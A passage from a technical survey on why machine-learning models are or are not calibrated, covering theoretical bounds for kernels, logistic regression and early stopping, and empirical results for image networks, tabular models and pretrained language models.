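Futami and Nitanda state this bound for the average of the logits over all T steps, using an inequality that requires the error to be a convex function of the logit. The error 1 − σ(g) is not convex when the logit g is negative, so that part of the proof fails. The rest of the calculation still proves the bound for the best of the T steps.

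The result also holds for wide two-layer networks in which gradient descent trains only the hidden weights. About γ⁻²ε⁻⁴ examples are again enough if the labels are separable with margin γ under a kernel built from the network's tangent functions at the start of training.

In all these results, the model is calibrated on the sample because it fits nearly every label, as the fully grown tree does. Only the limit on the model's complexity prevents it from failing on new data as the tree does, and that limit is enough only if the margin is large.

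The margin cannot stay large when labels are noisy, because the theorem also guarantees an error rate of at most ε on new data from the same number of examples. For the two types of patient, no classifier has an error rate below 20 per cent, so the theorem's conditions can never hold for ε below 0.2. A flexible kernel may still separate every training sample, but the margin must then shrink at least as fast as 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. The guarantee therefore covers problems where almost every true probability is near 0 or 1, and calibration adds least to accuracy in those problems.

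### Penalising the norm

Instead of limiting the number of steps, we can penalise the norm. Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, study predictors that minimise

(1/n) Σ (y_i − f(x_i))² + λ‖f‖².

They assume that the family contains f + h∘f for every member f and every 1-Lipschitz h with values between −1 and 1, and that no member has a norm above 1. Post-processing can then raise the penalty by at most λ. If the objective at f exceeds its minimum by err, the post-processing gap on the sample is at most λ + err, and hence

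training smCE ≤ √(λ + err).

This is the finite-sample counterpart of the theorem on penalised population loss.

No family of predictors with values between 0 and 1 satisfies the closure assumption literally. Taking h = 1 turns f into f + 1, which exceeds 1 unless f is zero everywhere, and if f is zero, applying h = 1 twice gives 2. We can avoid this by allowing only h for which f + h∘f stays between 0 and 1, as in the definition of the post-processing gap. The limit on the norm is harder to fix. When Fujisawa and Futami apply the theorem to kernels, they allow norms up to 1/√λ, so the penalty can be as large as 1 instead of λ.

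#### The Laplace kernel in one dimension

This difference matters for the Laplace kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−|x − x′|). Suppose two equally common inputs are 0.0002 apart, and one always has label 0 while the other always has label 1. Let λ = 0.0001, and let the predictor be f = u + b, where u is in the kernel's space and b is an unpenalised constant. A function that rises from 0 to 1 over such a short distance has a very large norm, so the minimiser predicts 0.25 and 0.75 instead. Its smCE is 0.0625. For this kernel, Fujisawa and Futami's bound approaches √λ = 0.01 as n grows, so the bound cannot be correct as stated.

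A valid bound, worked out here, follows from the first-order condition. At the minimum, for every function η in the space,

(1/n) Σ (y_i − f(x_i)) η(x_i) = λ⟨u, η⟩,

where ⟨u, η⟩ is the inner product that defines the norm. In one dimension, the squared norm for the Laplace kernel is

‖u‖² = ½ ∫ (u(x)² + u′(x)²) dx.

Let η = h(f) − h(b) for a 1-Lipschitz function h. Then η is nowhere larger in size than u and nowhere steeper, so ‖η‖ ≤ ‖u‖. The errors average zero because b has no penalty, so subtracting the constant h(b) makes no difference. Therefore

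training smCE ≤ λ‖u‖²,

provided that the fitted values lie between 0 and 1. The right-hand side is just the penalty term of the fitted model. In the two-input example it equals 0.0625, so the bound is exact. For cross-entropy plus the same penalty on the logit, the dual smCE is at most half the penalty term, and the fitted values need no restriction.

The one-dimensional case covers recalibration, where the only input is another model's output. In this setting, kernel logistic regression fitted on a separate recalibration sample is a more flexible alternative to Platt scaling.

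#### Higher dimensions and smoother kernels

The argument works because a Lipschitz function h can introduce kinks but not jumps, and the norm involves only first derivatives. With d features, functions in the Laplace kernel's space must have (d + 1)/2 derivatives, counting fractional ones, and a function with a kink has too few when d is 2 or more. The Gaussian kernel's space contains only infinitely smooth functions, so it excludes functions with kinks even in one dimension.

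In higher dimensions, f + h∘f lies outside the Laplace kernel's space for some h. Fujisawa and Futami state that this holds for every h, but it fails for h = 0. Leaving the space need not prevent calibration, since a smooth function can approximate h closely, as ReLU units did for networks. The effect on calibration depends on how large a norm the approximation requires.

For kernels without closure, they rely on universality, which means that the space can approximate any continuous function. If k never exceeds 1, their bound is

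smCE ≤ √(λ + 20/√(λn) + √(2 ln(2/δ)/n)).

For a fixed λ, the sample-size term falls like n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) under closure. The proof compares the fitted model with f*, the best predictor of any kind, so calibration here comes from being close to f*. But the bound includes only λ to account for approximating f*, regardless of the norm the approximation needs, and the two-input example violates this bound as well.

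#### Choosing the penalty

A small λ lets the model fit noise, while a large one prevents it from following the true probabilities. In the closure case, Fujisawa and Futami's bound is about √λ + 30/√(nλ) for a kernel that never exceeds 1. Even if we ignore the problem with the first term, the best λ gives a bound of 0.35 for a million examples, more than twice the smCE of the fully grown tree. This minimum falls like n^(−1/4), because λ has to shrink as n grows. Without closure, it falls like n^(−1/6).

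The experiments support the trade-off better than the rates. On synthetic data, the smCE of both kernel ridge regression (which uses squared loss) and kernel logistic regression fell and then rose as λ increased. For kernel logistic regression, it then approached zero at extremely large λ, where the predictor is close to the base rate. The main text describes these data as one-dimensional, but the appendix describes inputs with two features, so it is unclear whether these experiments test the one-dimensional theory. Fujisawa and Futami clearly did test that theory when they recalibrated a one-layer network on two image datasets, KITTI (driving scenes) and PCam (tissue samples). The smCE fell as they used more recalibration data and generally rose once λ passed its best value.

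### Logistic regression with many features

Finite data can cause miscalibration even when the model is correct and has far fewer parameters than examples. In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) studied logistic regression with d independent, normally distributed features and labels drawn from a logistic model with weights w*. Minimising the population loss recovers w*, which gives perfectly calibrated predictions. They instead fitted the weights to n examples without a penalty, letting d and n grow together with d/n approaching a small constant. For every prediction p between 0.5 and 1, the frequency of label 1 is then lower than p by an amount roughly proportional to d/n.

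Inputs that share the prediction p do not share a true probability. If θ is the angle between ŵ and w*, the frequency of label 1 among them is

E[σ( (|w*|/|ŵ|) · cos θ · ln(p/(1 − p)) + |w*| · sin θ · Z )],

where Z is a standard normal variable. Estimation noise makes ŵ too long and turns it away from w*, and both effects bring this frequency closer to ½. For example, if |w*| = 1, |ŵ| = 1.2 and cos θ = 0.9, events with a prediction of 0.90 occur only 83 per cent of the time. The training sample does not reveal the overconfidence, because the first-order equations make the training errors exactly uncorrelated with the logit. No change of temperature would lower the training loss.

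The resulting ECE is of order d/n, whereas the general bound of Liu and colleagues, based on excess loss, gives only √(d/n). When d/n is 0.01, the two orders are 0.01 and 0.1, apart from constants. The predictions typically differ from the true probabilities by order √(d/n), but most of this error cancels among inputs with the same prediction. The remaining error consistently makes the predictions overconfident when d grows with n, but would be about as likely to be positive as negative if the number of features stayed fixed as n grew.

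In simulations with 100 features and between 400 and 10,000 examples, Bai and colleagues found overconfidence at every sample size, in close agreement with the theory. They also fitted a logistic model to 25,000 images from five classes of CIFAR-10, with 3,072 features each, and found it overconfident on the test images. To rule out a misspecified model as the cause, they drew new labels from the fitted model and trained again, and the overconfidence got worse. However, with a specially designed curve in place of σ, convex just above zero, the fitted model was slightly underconfident for predictions between 0.50 and 0.51.

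Penalising the weights shortens ŵ, which counteracts the overconfidence. *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (2022) reports that increasing the penalty strength λ takes logistic regression from overconfident to underconfident, and that the λ at which the bias vanishes is nearly the same for predictions of 0.6 and 0.9. In this setting, a single well-chosen λ can therefore nearly calibrate predictions across the whole range. Bai and colleagues caution that the best penalty for calibration may not be the best for accuracy.

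### Early stopping

If there are at least as many features as examples, a weighted sum of the features can almost always separate the training labels. The training log loss then has no finite minimiser, and gradient descent makes the weights grow without limit. The predictions on new inputs approach 0 and 1, so the ECE approaches the error rate, and label noise sets a lower bound on that rate. The population log loss grows without bound.

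Early stopping avoids this when the model is well specified. When w* has a finite norm, the stopping rule in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, by Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, amounts to stopping as soon as the training loss falls to the loss of w* on the same sample, because a model that fits the sample better than the true probabilities do is fitting noise.

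The rate of convergence depends on how quickly the feature variances decrease. If the i-th feature has variance 1/i² and w* has a finite norm, the excess log loss falls like n^(−2/3), up to logarithmic factors, even with infinitely many features. By the earlier bound on ECE in terms of excess loss, the ECE falls at least as fast as n^(−1/3), again up to logarithmic factors. In a simulation with 2,000 features and 1,000 examples, the population log loss first fell close to its minimum, then rose as gradient descent began to fit every label.

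Stopping gradient descent early has much the same effect as a penalty on the squared weights. Wu and colleagues show that, for any smooth convex loss, each point on the gradient descent path can be paired with a penalised solution. The ratio of the two weight vectors' lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415, and the angle between them is at most 45 degrees.

If the model is misspecified, early stopping still brings the loss close to that of the best logistic model, under mild assumptions on the features. But the best logistic model may be miscalibrated, as the earlier counterexamples show, and early stopping cannot correct this.

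Since w* is unknown, the stopping time has to be chosen using held-out data. The same data can be used to check calibration, because the candidate models form a small family that does not depend on the held-out sample. With 100 candidate stopping times and 10,000 held-out examples, the bound for finite families implies with 95 per cent confidence that every measured smCE is within 0.041 + C/100 of its population value. It is better to choose the stopping time by held-out loss and use smCE as a check, because choosing the lowest smCE could select an uninformative model. For example, a model with zero weights predicts ½ for everyone and is perfectly calibrated when the two labels are equally common.

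## Do trained deep networks behave as the theory predicts?

The finite-sample bounds are too loose to explain why a large network is calibrated, and Błasiok and colleagues have no proof that training one leaves a small post-processing gap. A proof would need exact definitions of a deep network, of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with all its settings, and of the natural data used in practice. Błasiok and colleagues instead offer three informal arguments connecting the theorem to practice, each resting on assumptions that experiments can at least partly test.

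### Three routes from the theorem to practice

Simple post-processing of a state-of-the-art network's output should not lower its test loss. If it did, a few extra layers could compute the same function, and a practitioner who wanted the best possible network would have added them and retrained. This argument assumes that practitioners judge networks by test loss, and that training the deeper network reaches a loss at least as low as the best post-processing of the shallower one. A leading network whose test loss falls noticeably after simple post-processing would refute the prediction.

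Another route is the idea, mentioned earlier, that SGD implicitly minimises the loss plus an unidentified complexity penalty, and that post-processing raises this penalty only slightly. This is hard to refute without knowing the penalty. But if a Lipschitz post-processing could greatly lower the training loss of a converged network, it must also greatly raise the penalty, if the penalty exists.

The last route is a conjecture about SGD. In a deep enough network, moving from parameters that compute f to parameters that compute κ∘f may be an easy update, so by the end of training SGD would have made any such change that appreciably reduces the loss. Błasiok and colleagues call this informal and speculative. The earlier example of a hidden unit that outputs zero on every input shows that the conjecture cannot hold from every starting point. As a claim about typical training, it is false if ordinary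 converged networks often have a large gap on their own training data.

SGD uses only the training sample, so at best it makes a network locally optimal on that sample. Błasiok and colleagues use this to explain why networks from different periods differ in calibration. Earlier image classifiers fitted small datasets perfectly, and their low training loss was a poor guide to their test loss. Newer networks train on so much data that the two losses are nearly equal. If this explanation is right, networks should be calibrated on their training data and miscalibrated on new data when the training and test losses diverge.

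### Temperature scaling as a measurement of the gap

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, trained image and text classifiers and found most of them miscalibrated, typically with an ECE between 4 and 10 per cent. The image networks tended to be overconfident. To correct this, they used temperature scaling and chose the constant T on held-out validation data.

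Temperature scaling is a form of post-processing, so the fall in test loss it produces measures part of the gap. With two classes, it changes a logit t by t(1/T − 1), which is a 1-Lipschitz function of t whenever T is at least ½. This is one of the updates that define the dual gap, except that those updates also cap how far a logit may move. The last column of the table is calculated from the reported losses.

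| Network and dataset | Training images | ECE before | ECE after | Test loss before | Test loss after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 45,000 | 0.165 | 0.013 | 1.498 | 1.044 | 0.454 |
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-100 | 45,000 | 0.049 | 0.020 | 1.664 | 1.656 | 0.008 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 45,000 | 0.046 | 0.008 | 0.329 | 0.210 | 0.118 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 1.3 million | 0.055 | 0.019 | 0.896 | 0.866 | 0.030 |
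| ResNet-152, SVHN | 598,388 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.084 | 0.082 | 0.002 |

LeNet, a much older and smaller design, misclassifies 45 per cent of the CIFAR-100 test images, compared with 28 per cent for the ResNet. Its loss is higher, but changing the temperature hardly lowers it. The ResNets trained on more images also gain less from a change in temperature, as the explanation based on training and test loss predicts, although the datasets differ in other ways.

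If the ResNet's whole ECE on CIFAR-100 is overconfidence, the theorem for cross-entropy guarantees a gap of at least 2 × 0.165², or about 0.055. The measured fall in loss is eight times that, because cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily.

Guo and colleagues also followed a 110-layer network through training. Late in training, its test loss rose while its test error kept falling, from 29 to 27 per cent. Once the network fits nearly every training image, larger logits still reduce the training loss, but smaller logits would reduce the test loss.

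An engineer who picks the network with the lowest test error will therefore pick one trained past its lowest test loss, which weakens the case that engineers' choices lead to calibration. On CIFAR-100, ECE grew substantially as Guo and colleagues made a ResNet deeper or wider, and it also grew when they reduced weight decay. The added capacity could have represented a correction, but using it that way would not have lowered the training loss.

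On the CIFAR-100 ResNet, none of the five alternatives that Guo and colleagues tried, including more flexible corrections, reached a lower test loss than temperature scaling. Matrix scaling, which applies a general linear map to the 100 logits, has 10,100 parameters, and fitting them to 5,000 validation images raised the test loss to 2.564. Most of the detectable gap in this network was therefore an error in the overall scale of the logits, though a larger validation set might have revealed more.

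### Calibration on the training set

Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, separated what happens on the training data from what happens on new data:

test ECE ≤ training ECE + |test ECE − training ECE|.

"The Calibration Generalization Gap" makes two empirical claims about networks trained with cross-entropy. The first is that their ECE on the training set is close to zero. The second is that the gap between their test ECE and training ECE is no larger than the gap between their test error and training error. If both claims hold, a network that classifies new examples about as well as its training examples must be well calibrated.

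Their main experiments trained networks to distinguish cars from trucks in CIFAR-5m, a set of millions of synthetic images that imitate CIFAR-10. Some networks were trained 100 times on the same 10,000 images, while others kept receiving new ones. One network trained on repeated images was a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Its training and test ECE were both below 0.05 for roughly the first 1,000 batches, even while its test error was above 20 per cent. It then began to memorise the training images, and its training ECE went to zero while its test ECE rose until it was close to the test error, as happened with the fully grown tree. Test ECE stayed low when the training images were always new.

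A training ECE near zero at the end of training is weak evidence, since any network that fits every label will have a training ECE near zero. The early phase and the runs on new images are better evidence for the SGD conjecture, because the networks were still making mistakes on their training data and could have been miscalibrated there. They were already calibrated long before training ended, which is more than the conjecture requires. But 0.05 is a lenient threshold, only slightly below the ECE of 0.055 for the ImageNet ResNet in the table, which counts as miscalibrated.

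Carrell and colleagues acknowledge that neither claim is universally true and that they cannot yet say exactly where each one holds. The logistic model with three equally likely inputs is a counterexample to the first claim. With unlimited data, its training and test errors are equal, yet its ECE is 0.159 on both training and test data. So a small generalisation gap is not enough for calibration, and the model must also be able to correct its miscalibration on the training data.

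The optimiser's settings matter as well. Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026), in *Calibration in One Go*, trained ResNet-101 networks on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In one variant they kept ordinary cross-entropy but gave the final layer a lower learning rate than the other layers. This improved calibration on test data to about the level that corrections after training achieve. Learning rates don't change the loss's stationary points, so the improvement must come from which of these points training approaches, or from where it stops on the way. This doesn't contradict the SGD conjecture, which concerns the training loss, but it means that the architecture, loss and data alone do not determine the gap on new data.

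### Later architectures and underconfidence

By 2021 the trend towards overconfidence seemed to have ended. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, which do not rely on convolutions, were accurate and well calibrated. Their developers had pretrained them on large labelled datasets, which fits the idea that training and test loss now nearly coincide.

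Other results in the same study do not fit that idea well. BiT, a family of ResNets, comes in versions pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. More pretraining data made the networks more accurate, but for one network size the ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 respectively. This might be because every version was fine-tuned on the same ImageNet training set, so the sample used in the last stage never grew. But the vision transformers were fine-tuned on that set too, so this explanation also makes it harder to credit large datasets for their good calibration.

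After temperature scaling, vision transformers were also better calibrated than BiT networks of equal accuracy, and changing the size or pretraining of a BiT network did not remove the difference. The distinction between training and test loss gives no reason to expect this difference. Minderer and colleagues suspect that the architecture is responsible. They also warn that for BiT networks, ECE can rise or fall with classification error, depending on the number of bins.

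In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that three more recent designs, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were underconfident rather than overconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt classified 86.2 per cent of the images correctly with an ECE of 0.094, while an older vision transformer classified 81.8 per cent correctly with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECEs to 0.016 and 0.021 respectively.

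Fitting the training labels too closely can't explain underconfidence, because it makes a network too confident. If all of ConvNeXt's ECE is underconfidence, the theorem guarantees that some post-processing would lower its test loss by at least 2 × 0.094², or about 0.018. So the developers of a very accurate network had not made a simple improvement, which refutes the literal claim that developers will already have made any such improvement. Temperature scaling never changes which class ranks first, so a developer who compares networks by accuracy has no reason to try it.

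A likely cause is that training did not minimise a proper loss on the real labels. Hekler and colleagues note that recent networks use more elaborate regularisation, but they do not isolate its effect. Label smoothing, a common technique, shows how large the effect can be. It typically gives 90 per cent of the weight to the true label and spreads the other 10 per cent evenly over all K classes. For a class with true probability p, the prediction that minimises cross-entropy is then

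0.9p + 0.1/K.

With 1,000 classes, a network that would otherwise be calibrated at 86.2 per cent accuracy would have an average confidence of 77.6 per cent and an ECE of 0.086, close to the 0.094 that Hekler and colleagues measured. This calculation does not establish the cause, since other techniques can also lower confidence. But a network trained on altered labels can be locally optimal for its own objective and still miscalibrated, however much data it has.

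### Subgroups and tabular data

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, tested whether trained models are calibrated within subgroups as well as overall. They trained more than 1,000 models on five tabular datasets and defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each dataset, mostly by traits such as race, gender and age. They then applied two kinds of correction that search for miscalibrated groups, one from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues and one from Haghtalab and colleagues. The table gives their results on MEPS, a US survey of medical spending, measured with a version of ECE that smooths over nearby predictions instead of sorting them into bins.

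| Model | Overall error | Worst group | Worst group, Hébert-Johnson | Worst group, Haghtalab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.024 | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.076 |
| Random forest | 0.021 | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.101 |
| Logistic regression | 0.022 | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.090 |
| Decision tree | 0.047 | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| Support vector machine | 0.072 | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.164 | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.155 |

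Neither correction significantly improved the first three models. The pattern largely agrees with the theory. Neural networks and logistic regression minimise cross-entropy, which is a proper loss. Support vector machines minimise hinge loss, which is not proper, and naive Bayes models the features of each class separately instead of minimising a loss on its predictions. A decision tree can change the probability it predicts at each leaf, but a leaf with few training examples gives a poor estimate. Logistic regression is better calibrated than the theory guarantees for such a restricted family, presumably because the true probabilities in these data are close to a logistic curve.

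A model may not be multicalibrated even if a correction fails to improve it. The neural network's error in its worst group is more than three times its overall error. Some of this difference is due to chance, since in a group of 100 people with a true risk of 20 per cent, the observed frequency differs from the risk by about 0.03 on average. The corrections also need data that could otherwise train the model. Hébert-Johnson's algorithm gives identical results in every row, probably because its best setting reserved all the training data for the correction.

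On HMDA, a dataset of mortgage applications, correction lowered the worst-group error of all three well-calibrated models by 0.03 to 0.07. It also helped in five of six experiments with image and language models. For a vision transformer on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images, the worst-group error fell from 0.07 to 0.02. These results do not contradict Błasiok and colleagues' theorem about multicalibration in large networks, because the theorem assumes a nearly minimal population loss, which fine-tuning on a finite sample may not reach.

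Tabular foundation models take the labelled rows of a new table as input and predict the remaining rows without further training. Developers often pretrain these models on synthetic tables. Because developers can generate as many tables as they like, the training and test losses should be close. By the theory, we would then expect the models to be calibrated on average over the synthetic tables, but this may not carry over to real tables, which come from a different source.

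The measurements so far are mixed:

- *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026) applied seven such models to features from frozen image and text encoders. The best had an ECE of 0.019, compared with 0.037 for the best classical method.
- In *TabReliBench* (2026), which ranks models on 81 regression datasets by how far the coverage of their 80 per cent prediction intervals is from 80 per cent, the foundation model TabICLv2 had a mean rank of 4.0 and RealMLP, a conventional neural network, had 8.1.
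- *TabTune* (2025) reports that the ECE of an earlier TabICL on one benchmark suite ranged from 0.037 to 0.203, depending on how its users adapted it to the task.
- *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) tested three current models on simulated patients whose true risks were known, and reached the conclusion in its title. Earlier studies on real patients had found TabPFN well calibrated in some settings and less so for rare outcomes.

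### When the distribution changes

A post-processing gap of zero on one distribution implies nothing about the gap on another. Suppose again that type A and type B patients have disease risks of 0.2 and 0.8. If the types are equally common, the predictor that gives everyone 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. At a clinic where 80 per cent of patients are type B, 68 per cent of all patients are ill, so the same predictor has an ECE of 0.18, although neither type's risk has changed.

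A predictor that is calibrated within each type stays calibrated for any mixture of the two, which is a practical reason to want multicalibration. The ground truth f* also stays calibrated when the mixture changes. If the risks themselves change, neither is guaranteed to stay calibrated.

Minderer and colleagues measured the effect with ImageNet-C, which adds blur, pixelation and other corruptions to ImageNet images at five levels of severity. Classification error and ECE generally rose with severity, but ECE rose more slowly for vision transformers and MLP-Mixer. Larger networks were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary images but better calibrated on heavily corrupted ones.

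For the underconfident networks, Hekler and colleagues found that ECE fell as corruption became more severe, because corruption raises confidence relative to accuracy and so partly offset the initial underconfidence. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set, the ECE of the recent networks was 0.022 to 0.037 lower than on ImageNet, while that of the older ones was 0.016 to 0.051 higher. Since the lower ECE comes from two opposite errors that happen to offset each other, recalibration can raise ECE under shift. A temperature fitted on clean images removes the underconfidence that would have offset the shift. For EVA, temperature scaling raised ECE by 0.018 at the fourth level of corruption and by 0.034 at the fifth.

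One response is to choose the temperature on the new data, which can be done without labels. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) does this for CLIP and SigLIP, models that score how well images match captions. Their raw similarity scores give nearly uniform probabilities, so the method chooses the temperature that brings their predictions closest to those of another classifier. That classifier typically becomes somewhat overconfident under distribution shift, so matching its predictions can make CLIP and SigLIP overconfident too.

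### Is the explanation circular?

The theorem makes a small post-processing gap and a small smCE equivalent up to a square. It is therefore nearly circular to say that a network is calibrated because no simple post-processing lowers its test loss. Measuring the gap with temperature scaling does not help, because it requires the same kind of held-out labels as measuring calibration directly.

We can often predict the gap from a model's architecture and training. A network that trains repeatedly on the same 10,000 images until it fits them all should have a large gap, and one that trains on new images at every step should have a small one. Label smoothing should cause underconfidence. These predictions could have turned out wrong, and the first two held in experiments by Carrell and colleagues. Their bound on the difference between training and test ECE is also a quantitative prediction that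 uses only error rates.

The reply is weaker for the remaining differences. It does not explain why vision transformers are better calibrated than BiT networks at equal accuracy, or why slowing the final layer helps. Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks were consistently better calibrated than transformers on four medical imaging datasets, whereas Minderer and colleagues had found the reverse on ImageNet. It is circular to attribute each of these results to a smaller gap after measuring calibration.

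One could avoid this problem by testing the SGD conjecture with the earlier bound based on tangent functions. Under that bound, the dual smCE on the training data is at most Cγ + δ, where γ is the length of the gradient, and C and δ describe how well small parameter steps can imitate a change to the logit. C and δ depend only on the inputs and the parameters, so one could compute them for a trained network without labels, then use them with the final gradient to predict how well calibrated the network is on its training set.

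## Why are pretrained language models calibrated, and what breaks it?

Nakkiran and colleagues ran a similar label-free test on language models. They predicted from the questions alone when a model would be calibrated, then measured its calibration error. Their theory is about base models, which have had only pretraining. During pretraining, a model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and its developers minimise cross-entropy against the token that follows. A base model is therefore an ordinary classifier with one class per token, trained with a proper loss.

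A model is next-token calibrated if the tokens to which it gives a probability of 0.3 come next 30 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. When the answer to a multiple-choice question is a single token, such as A or B, next-token calibration is calibration of the answer. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's 2023 measurements of GPT-4 on such questions. The pretrained model was well calibrated, but the version after reinforcement learning was not.

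Calibration is harder to guarantee for open-ended questions, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Next-token calibration does not guarantee that their total probability is calibrated, just as calibrated probabilities for "cat" and "dog" need not add up to a calibrated probability for "cat or dog".

### Confidence in a meaning

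Nakkiran and colleagues define a model's confidence by sampling many answers to one question and grouping those that mean the same. The largest group is the model's answer, and its share of the samples is the confidence. If 35 of 50 answers name Paris, the confidence is 0.7. The model is semantically calibrated if, among questions with a confidence of 0.7, its answer is correct 70 per cent of the time.

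A model could sample its answers in the right proportions and still state a wrong percentage when asked how sure it is. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of miscalibration, including a model's misjudgement of its own competence.

### Miscalibration as a missed reduction in loss

To connect semantic calibration to cross-entropy, we need a way to change the probability of a whole group of answers. Let p(z) be the model's probability for the complete answer z to a given question. Exponential tilting replaces it with

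p(z)·e^(w(z)), rescaled so that the total is 1.

This is the earlier multi-class update for cross-entropy, applied to whole answers. Nakkiran and colleagues consider tilts in which w(z) equals τ(v) for every answer z in the largest group and 0 for every other answer, where v is the largest group's total probability and τ can be any function from [0,1] to [−1,1]. For example, if τ were negative near 0.7 and zero elsewhere, the tilt would lower confidences of about 70 per cent and leave others unchanged.

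They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in its semantic confidence if and only if no tilt of this kind lowers its cross-entropy. Their proof uses the general theory for many classes, but a calculation with two outcomes is enough. Let c be 1 if the correct answer belongs to the largest group and 0 otherwise. Before rescaling, the tilted probabilities add up to 1 − v + v·e^τ, so the loss on the question changes by

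ln(1 − v + v·e^τ) − cτ.

This loss is convex in τ, and its slope at τ = 0 is v − c. If the model is calibrated, the slope averages zero among questions with the same v, so no τ can lower their average loss. If the model is miscalibrated, a small τ of the right sign lowers the loss.

The expression is also exactly the change in two-class cross-entropy when the logit of v increases by τ, so the earlier two-class bounds apply however many strings the model can produce. If τ may range from −4 to 4, the largest reduction in loss lies between 2·ECE² and 4·ECE, where ECE is the calibration error of the semantic confidences.

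Suppose a model is right on 60 per cent of the questions where its confidence is 70 per cent. The best tilt for those questions, τ ≈ −0.44, lowers the loss by 0.023 per question.

### Making the change one token at a time

A language model has no single output for the probability of a group. To reduce its confidence in Paris, it must change the probabilities of individual tokens, starting with the first. Nakkiran and colleagues work out the required change. At each step, the probability of a candidate token is multiplied by

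1 + (e^τ − 1)·g,

and then the probabilities are rescaled. Here g is the probability that the finished answer will fall in the originally largest group, given everything written so far and the candidate token.

Suppose a model has three possible first tokens and names Paris 70 per cent of the time instead of the correct 60 per cent.

| First token | Probability | Chance of ending in Paris | New probability |
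|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.34 |
| It's | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.52 |
| Lyon | 0.10 | 0 | 0.13 |

The token "It's" becomes more likely, even though 60 per cent of its continuations name Paris, because that is below the model's average of 70 per cent. After "It's", the same rule lowers the probability of Paris from 60 to 49 per cent. The overall probability of Paris comes to 60 per cent.

The formula uses only v, g and the original token probabilities, so a small circuit with access to v and g can compute the tilted model. Both quantities depend on how likely the model is to reach each answer, not on which answer is correct. The model has to be able to predict these likelihoods before it starts writing.

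### What is proved and what is conjectured

The explanation has three links:

| Link | Status |
|---|---|
| Semantic calibration is equivalent to local optimality under the tilts | proved |
| If a model can predict its own answers in advance, the tilts are easy to learn | proved only that a small circuit can represent them |
| Pretraining leaves no easily learned improvement unused | conjectured |

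Nakkiran and colleagues cite the theorem on large networks by Błasiok and colleagues as partial support for the last link, but the theorem does not cover stochastic gradient descent. A network may also be able to represent a change without being able to learn it, as the earlier example of the inactive hidden unit showed.

The conjecture is more plausible for language models than for image classifiers. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that developers of language models watch the test loss and stop training before it rises, whereas developers of image classifiers often train past that point.

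Calibrating the whole list of answer probabilities, instead of only the largest, corresponds to a much larger class of tilts. The equivalence still holds, but Nakkiran and colleagues do not expect a model to learn so many tilts, so they predict calibration only for the top answer.

#### The evaluation distribution

Calibration on each test set requires local optimality on that test set. Local optimality on the pretraining text as a whole is not enough, because a model could be overconfident on trivia and underconfident on arithmetic, with the errors cancelling on average. Nakkiran and colleagues treat this as a form of multicalibration, in which the tilts may also depend on which dataset a question comes from. The model must then be able to recognise the type of question as well as predict its own answers.

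Trivia questions are easy to recognise, but correcting the predictions on them may barely reduce the average loss. If such questions make up one millionth of the training text, the correction that lowers the loss by 0.023 per question lowers the average loss by only 0.000000023. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that each test set resembles a reasonably large part of the pretraining data. They expect the theory to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where the popular answer in the training text is often wrong.

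### Results for base models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They used two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (grade-school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level), and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. They prompted the models for a short answer, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, a chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. They sampled 50 responses to each question.

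Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered briefly or in a sentence. Calibration did not improve with accuracy, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. The table gives the calibration errors for three sizes of Qwen3 on OpenMathInstruct-2, where "tuned" means the version trained further to follow instructions.

| Model | Base, short | Base, sentence | Base, chain of thought | Tuned, short | Tuned, sentence | Tuned, chain of thought |
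|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.941 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.951 | 0.504 | 0.154 |

The errors near 0.95 should be read with caution. A model gets an error that large only if it gives nearly the same answer in every sample and is almost always wrong. Some Qwen models wrote out their reasoning even when the prompt asked for a short answer. Nakkiran and colleagues discarded those responses, so the short answers that remained may not represent what the models can do.

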